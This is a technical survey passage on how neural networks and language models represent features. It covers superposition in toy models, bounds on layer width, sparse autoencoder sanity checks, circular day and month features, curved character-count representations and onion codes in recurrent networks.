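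Errors also arise when several features are present at once, which happens less often when features are sparse. The chance that two or more of the five are present is 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity and 8 per cent at 90 per cent. Once features are sparse enough, the benefit of storing another one outweighs the occasional confusion. The network switches abruptly between storing a feature and dropping it. In a pentagon of equally important features, making one of them about 2.5 times rarer than the rest caused the network to drop it and rearrange the other four as two opposite pairs.

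Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets with its dimensionality,

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. For vectors of length 1, the other values follow from the angles:

| Arrangement | Dot products with the other features | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
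| Opposite pair | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | −0.5, −0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 |

Each of the five features in a pentagon takes up 2/5 of a dimension, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions they share. Scherlis and colleagues proved in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) that this total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

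In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at these fractions and a few others, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron. The network had divided its features into small groups at right angles to one another, so features interfered only with others in their group. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern by proving that features which use up the toy network's whole capacity must form evenly spread, mutually perpendicular groups.

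Elhage and colleagues suspected that such tidy shapes are partly a quirk of their set-up, and Scherlis and colleagues' model supports this. It replaces the ReLU with a quadratic function, and it can favour one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small polygons. Sparsity still matters in the quadratic model, because independent features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of a variable's spread comes from rare extreme values, is above 3. A yes-or-no feature passes that threshold when it is present in fewer than about 21 per cent of inputs or more than about 79 per cent.

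### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to work out completely. Shi and colleagues take two independent features, each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and store them in a single number, h = first − second. One decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder reads them as p + h/2 and p − h/2. For p = 0.05, the four possible inputs give:

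| Present | Probability | h | ReLU readings | Linear readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55, −0.45 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45, 0.55 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder fails only when both features are present. Its average squared error is p² = 0.0025 per feature, and each feature's variance is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so it explains about 95 per cent of the variance. The linear decoder explains exactly 50 per cent, however rare the features are, because raising its estimate of the first feature when that feature is present also makes the estimate wrongly negative when only the second is present.

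The total error with the ReLU is 0.005. Storing the first feature perfectly and always reading the second as absent would give 0.05, ten times as much. With a linear decoder, sharing the dimension gives a total error of 0.0475, the same as storing only one feature and always outputting the other's average.

A low probe score therefore does not necessarily mean that a feature is missing. In this example, a linear probe that predicts the feature's value would explain only half the variance, so a researcher might conclude that the layer represents the feature poorly, even though almost all the information is there. But a linear probe used as a classifier, which outputs "present" whenever h is above 0.5, would be right 99.75 per cent of the time, because the cut-off has the same effect as the ReLU.

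Superposition also causes a problem for interventions, because the effect of an edit depends on which features the input already has. Adding 1 to h adds the first feature to an input that has neither. If the input has only the second feature, the same edit moves h from −1 to 0, which removes that feature without adding the first.

### How many features fit?

The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This fact, often cited to explain why superposition works, concerns only pairs of directions, and interference from many active features adds up. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. If 100 other features are active with value 1, their combined effect on a reading is around 0.16 when the errors have random signs, and 1.6, which is larger than the signal, when they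 all have the same sign.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how wide a layer must be to rule out such failures. Suppose there are d features, at most k are active at once, and the same linear probes must read every feature to within a small error, whichever features are active. Each overlap must be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. Since overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, a width of about k² log d is enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, but the number active at once cannot.

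They also prove that every arrangement needs a width of at least about (k²/log k) × log(d/k), so no other arrangement does much better. The proof starts from a table of every probe's response to every feature, which should be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. Because all the information passes through a layer of limited width, a theorem by Alon shows that every big enough part of the table must contain a large error. A counting argument then shows that some probe has at least 2k of these errors, at least k of them with the same sign. Activating k features whose errors share a sign pushes the probe's total error over the limit.

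A more elaborate decoder can work with a much narrower layer than linear probes need. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, it chooses the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which favours lists with few active features. With suitable feature directions and k of d features active, this recovers every feature exactly at a width of about k log(d/k), a result from compressed sensing. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width this decoder needs and roughly quadruples the width linear probes need. A layer could therefore hold features that this decoder would find but that the next layer could not read reliably, because it starts with weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues had treated storing features along directions and reading them linearly as two aspects of the same property.

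Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probes does not change the near-quadratic requirement. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU was essential. That decoder fails when both features are present and scores well because this is rare, whereas the theorem allows no failures on any combination. Real networks need only do well on average, so the theorem may overstate the width they need.

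### When overlap helps

These calculations mostly treat features as independent, but in real text they are not. Elhage and colleagues found that their network gives features that occur together directions at right angles if it can, and nearby directions if it cannot. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions.

Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real word statistics. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most common words, excluding words like "the", appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. Overlap often improved the reconstruction. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", usually correctly. When a passage lists all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

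Words related to the Beatles are the clearest example. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed almost nothing. In real passages, it explained over half of the variance of these words, and it reconstructed "Beatles" better in 81 per cent of the passages containing it than when the word appeared alone. The network therefore reconstructs the word partly from the other words in the passage, while the bias and the ReLU suppress most false positives in passages about similar subjects.

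Where features share structure in this way, even a linear decoder can work. One explained 98 per cent of the variance of the months, although no two of them were at right angles. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, using a cut-off of one half, they counted 522 words in linear superposition, all very frequent, and 4,073 that needed a non-linear decoder. Narrow layers favour linear superposition. So does weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, because sharing directions requires smaller weights than storing every word at full strength. Similar overlaps may explain the circles of months and days in language models.

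### Do trained networks use superposition?

In the toy experiments, researchers choose the features and can inspect their directions. The evidence for superposition in trained language models is less direct, because researchers know neither the features nor their directions.

Polysemantic neurons prompted the idea of superposition, but they are weak evidence for it because they can also arise from the rotation described above or by chance. Lecomte and colleagues showed that a network's random initial weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and that noise or penalties during training can keep them there. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), this can happen even when neurons outnumber features. The same review cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, who found many features in superposition in early layers and dedicated neurons for some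 high-level features in the middle layers.

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, are the main tool for finding feature directions. Researchers have used them to find directions for DNA sequences and legal terms in small language models, and later scaled them up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding more directions than dimensions does not in itself support superposition, because researchers set the number of directions in advance, often at 16 to 64 times the number of dimensions. To support superposition, the directions must also be ones that the network itself uses.

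Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four leading autoencoder designs each explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The test is hard because k log(d/k) is about 100 for 20 active features out of 3,200, so the 100 dimensions are near the scale at which even an ideal search starts to fail. But the result shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well with mostly wrong directions.

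They then turned to Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. In one version, every direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, while training adjusted everything else freely. Its scores were close to those of a fully trained autoencoder:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
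| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one direction | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact and sparing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training can still change the directions in the restricted version substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any target, whereas unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Autoencoders whose directions stayed completely fixed are a cleaner comparison. They matched the trained ones at detecting concepts (0.70 each in one setting) but were worse at explaining variance (0.58 against 0.85) and at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74), so learned directions matter for some purposes. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such. They provide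 strong evidence that good scores on these tests do not establish that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

The evidence is stronger in the last layer, where the word vectors are known. There are tens of thousands of them in a few thousand dimensions, so they must overlap, yet the model still picks suitable next words. This evidence is only about the words themselves, so we can infer little from it about more abstract features in the middle layers.

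### A possible link to scaling laws

Larger language models make smaller prediction errors, following a smooth curve known as a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that superposition helps explain this curve. They trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' network at different widths and used weight decay to control how many features it stored.

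With little superposition, a network of width m stores roughly the m most common features, and its error comes from the ones it leaves out. How the error changes with width then depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the error comes from overlaps between the feature vectors. The squared overlap between many vectors in m dimensions is about 1/m at best, so doubling the width halves the error. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, unless a few features dominate.

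Language models come close to this prediction. In four families of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps between word vectors fell roughly as 1/m. After subtracting a constant for the unpredictability of language itself, Liu and colleagues found that the error fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, and their theory predicts a power of 1.

The agreement is suggestive, but random vectors also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so the first finding would hold without any special arrangement. The second finding could have other causes. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the error must come from the layers' processing. They also mention a rival model in which averaging out noise across many parameters produces the same 1/m curve, although they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.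 They don't explain why language models end up in strong superposition, which they had to induce in the toy network by pushing its vectors toward length 1.

A follow-up, *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), found that the 1/m curve begins only above a critical width. Below it, the toy network leaves some features out even when all are equally common, and extra width reduces the error slowly. The critical width grows roughly as k log(d/k), the same form as the width that compressed sensing requires, with k now the average number of active features. With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, that expression gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Applying the result to a language model would require reliable figures for how many features it has and how many are active at once, and nobody has either.

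## Features that are not single directions

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, every feature is a single number stored along one direction. Researchers have since found three kinds of exception, which contradict different parts of the linear representation hypothesis. Some features, such as the day of the week, need a plane, so not every feature has a single direction. Some quantities, such as the number of characters in a line of text, follow a curve through several dimensions, so a larger value does not always mean a longer step in the same direction. And some small networks encode information in a way that no linear probe can read.

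### The days of the week on a circle

What looks like one feature spread over a plane may be two unrelated features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) therefore defines a feature as reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, while dog breeds that each have their own direction are never active together. A feature that cannot be split this way is irreducible.

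Seven days evenly spaced around a circle come close to the ideal case. Each horizontal position allows at most two vertical positions, so the coordinates are not independent. No line passes through more than two of the seven points, so no choice of axes can make one coordinate zero for most days. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues score features by how closely they meet each condition.

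Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping similar sparse autoencoder directions. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the days of the week ranked 9th on the two scores combined, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. All three formed circles, and the days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The researchers do not know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

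A circle suits calendar arithmetic. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day n can be placed n/7 of a turn around the circle. Saturday, day 5, is then at (−0.22, −0.97). Adding two days moves it another 2/7 of a turn, to Monday at (1, 0). On a straight line, 5 + 2 gives 7, which is not a day, so the network would need another step to subtract 7.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

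In the two larger models, they trained a linear probe with two outputs to read the starting day's position on the circle. They then moved that position to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the edit made the new answer about 13 times as likely as the old one (geometric mean), or about 7 times as likely when they used the autoencoder's plane instead of fitting a new one. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer followed the point's angle.

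These edits are good evidence that the models identify the starting day by its place on the circle, but they don't establish that the models then find the answer by rotating that point around the circle.

### Counting characters along a curve

Emails and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that continues such a text must predict where each line ends. Because it receives words as arbitrary symbols, it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe on an early layer also explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character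 count. A curve can advance steadily in one direction while bending through others, so the probe's success does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

Why would a network bend a simple count? One reason is that a curve keeps neighbouring values further apart without needing longer activations. Suppose that no activation may be longer than 1. If 150 counts lie evenly on a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 0.013 apart. On a circle of radius 1 they are 0.042 apart. Now combine that circle with a second one that turns ten times as fast:

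h = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 10θ, sin 10θ) / √2,

where θ advances by 1/150 of a turn for each character. Every activation still has length 1, but neighbours are now 0.30 apart. (The ends of this toy curve meet, which would be no use for real counting.) The cost is that counts 7 apart are 1.42 apart, while counts 15 apart are only 0.44 apart, because the fast circle has come back to where it started. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Haiku. They also appeared in a simulation in which points confined to a few dimensions attracted their neighbours and repelled all the others.

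Curves also let the next layer compute more functions of the count with a weighted sum. On a circle, the dot product with the point for 42 is highest at 42 and falls off on both sides, whereas a weighted sum along a straight line can only rise or fall with the count. Haiku appears to use this in its attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Some heads rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that their dot product peaks when the line is nearly full. One such head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads peak at different distances, which resolves the ambiguity.

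Removing the six-dimensional subspace changed Haiku's predictions substantially only where a line break came next. In another experiment, the current line was 42 characters long, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum.", would have added ten characters, including the space before it. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for a different count. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. These interventions test the subspace as a whole. The evidence that the shape of the curve matters comes from the attention heads, where the cosine similarity between matching points on the two curves rose from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1 after the rotation.

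### What distance along a curve means

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a general theory of such shapes. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as dates on a yearly cycle. They assume that each value has its own point in activation space, that nearby values have nearby points, and that the cosine similarity between the points for two close values depends only on the distance between those values. Under these assumptions, the length of the path along the curve between two points is proportional to the distance between their values. Straight-line distance can be misleading. In the toy curve, counts 15 apart are 15 times as far apart as neighbouring counts when measured along the curve, but only about 1.5 times as far apart in a straight line.

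Modell and colleagues' clearest test used the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with the recent ones more spread out. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between years on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the one from 1900 to 1910. They chose the logarithm after even spacing had failed, so the fit needs checking on other models. They also found that the day and month circles in Mistral curve through a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show, so the day of the week is both a feature that needs several dimensions and a value on a curve.

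Language models represent numbers with a related structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the activation for a whole number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of its position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line and the circles together form a kind of spiral. To find the last digit of 37 + 48, a model could add seven tenths of a turn to eight tenths on the circle that repeats every 10. The result is one and a half turns, which corresponds to 5.

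They tested the spiral by running GPT-J on an addition problem and replacing the activation for the first number with a reconstruction of the activation for a different number. This raised the score of the answer that matched the new number by 7.21 when the reconstruction used the nine-quantity spiral, and by 6.13 when it used the nine directions of greatest variation. Substituting the real activation raised the score by 8.34. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But when the task was to multiply by 1.5, the spiral did worse than the directions of greatest variation (5.16 against 6.65), so the model probably stores more about a number than the spiral captures.

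Steering is harder when a concept's values lie on a curve, because no fixed vector moves every value along by one step. On the circle of days, the vector from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the vector from Thursday to Friday. Moving gradually in a straight line between two values also misses the values in between. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation's distance from the centre of the circle is only 22 per cent of the radius, so it hardly represents any day. Modell and colleagues suggest learning the map from values to points on the curve and using that to steer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies this kind of steering, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) studies how to find curves among overlapping features.

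### A code that no linear probe can read

Circles and curves still occupy a subspace that researchers can find with linear methods. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that does not occupy such a subspace. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and store all their memory in one activation, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. Networks with 48 or 64 numbers per activation repeated 95 to 97 per cent of sequences correctly. These networks represented each symbol by a vector that pointed in the same direction wherever the symbol occurred, and encoded the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude.

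Two symbols and one dimension are enough to see how this works. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and store the second symbol at a tenth of the size of the first:

| Sequence | h |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| A, B | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| B, A | −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 |
| B, B | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 |

The sign of h gives the first symbol. If that symbol is A, the network subtracts 1, and the sign of the result gives the second symbol. If it is B, the network adds 1 instead. A linear probe cannot read the second symbol directly, because from the lowest value of h to the highest that symbol is B, A, B, A, and no single threshold separates the As from the Bs. Any weights that respond to the second symbol respond ten times as strongly to the first. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each symbol's contribution before it can read the next.

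The usual linear intervention searches for a separate subspace for each position and swaps its contents between two sequences. It worked every time in networks with 1,024 numbers per activation and never in those with 48 or 64, which have no such subspaces. An edit designed for the onion code subtracts the old symbol's vector from the new symbol's, scales the difference to suit the position, and adds it to the activation. It succeeded 83 to 87 per cent of the time in the small networks. It also succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in the large ones, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses the onion code. The failure of linear edits in the small networks is better evidence, as is the finding that only probes that decoded the symbols one after another could recover the sequence in the 64-number networks.

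The onion code saves space, since a small network needs only 30 directions instead of the roughly 300 that separate positions would require. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might use something similar, because they also have to fit many features into limited space, but they did not test any large language models. The table of counterexamples in Lee and colleagues' survey lists the code only for this kind of recurrent network. The code's use is also narrow, because the network can only retrieve the symbols in order.

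### Does linear have to mean one-dimensional?

Chris Olah gave the main defence of the hypothesis in a 2024 note, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* On his view, a representation is linear if features combine by adding and become stronger by scaling, even if a feature has more than one dimension. A French sentence about Saturday can add the vector for French to Saturday's point on the circle, and a stronger mention of Saturday can move that point outward. The circles that Engels and colleagues found do vary in radius in this way, making the whole shape closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues accept this reading of "linear" and say they dispute only the claim that features are one-dimensional. Yao and colleagues also treat linearity and dimension separately.

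The onion code is a more serious problem for Olah's version of the hypothesis. The activation is still a sum of scaled vectors, but shrinking a symbol's vector moves the symbol to a later position instead of making it weaker. According to Csordás and colleagues, Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in his sense, "it's back to the drawing board". So far the evidence for onion codes comes from small networks on an artificial task.

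His definition makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Any 150 points fit in a subspace of 149 dimensions, so it is uninformative to say only that the character counts lie in some subspace. Gurnee and colleagues' finding is informative because six dimensions were nearly enough to contain them. A claim about a multidimensional feature therefore needs to include the number of dimensions.

### One feature or seven?

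When a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, they could be one feature with seven values or seven features with overlapping directions. Prieto and colleagues showed that the circle alone is not enough to tell which. Their network received the months as twelve separate words and still arranged them in a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a ring, the features formed a circle when the layer was narrow and pairs pointing in opposite directions as it widened. The circle disappeared completely once every feature had its own dimension.

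This exposes a weakness in the definition of an irreducible feature, which may detect compression rather than a property of the concept. If a network stored the seven days of the week along seven perpendicular directions, they would count as reducible, like the breeds of dog, but they would count as irreducible if the network compressed them into a plane. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical and takes no account of interventions.

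One result in Mistral suggests a continuous feature. The activation for "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday on the circle of days, and the activation for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday. But a mixture of a strong Monday feature and a weak Tuesday feature would land in the same place as "very late on Monday".

A sharper experiment would put two days into one activation. On the circle, adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives a vector that points in Tuesday's direction and is 1.25 times as long. If the network has a single day feature in that plane, it should behave as if the text said Tuesday. If it still answers correctly about both Monday and Wednesday, it must have separate information about them outside the plane. The result could differ between tasks, since a model might use the circle for arithmetic and separate directions for recalling what happens on Mondays.

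Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the list of features as equivalent descriptions of the character count. Ten sparse-autoencoder features, with two or three active at a time, closely reproduce the curve of 150 counts. The researchers prefer the curve when they can find one, because describing a simple operation such as a rotation in terms of features splits it into many small interactions. But this curve was easy to look for only because they already knew which quantity to measure.

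### If any shape is allowed

Researchers who look beyond straight lines need some limit on the shapes they accept. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without one in a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In this test, researchers look for a reversible map from activations to the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on two inputs, replace one variable's value in the second run with its value from the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

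Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and almost any algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has an activation that leads to it. Each activation then identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table, sending each transplanted variable to an activation that happens to produce the required answer.

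In practice, such maps fit even networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a model had to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models matched an algorithm with one variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, models with random weights passed the test 100 per cent of the time. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score, and scores during training roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. Hewitt and Liang found the same fault in large probes, which could learn random tags almost as well as real grammar.

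Testing a map on new data provides some protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did poorly. Allowing only linear maps is a stricter safeguard, but it would have missed the onion code. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify this preference, partly because even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

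The circle, the spiral and the onion code are much less flexible than the maps in the theorem, because each follows a short formula that researchers can write down before the test. The spiral's failure on shuffled numbers is reassuring evidence of this limit. The onion edit is less reassuring because it also worked on large networks that store positions in separate subspaces, so its success does not show which kind of code a network uses.
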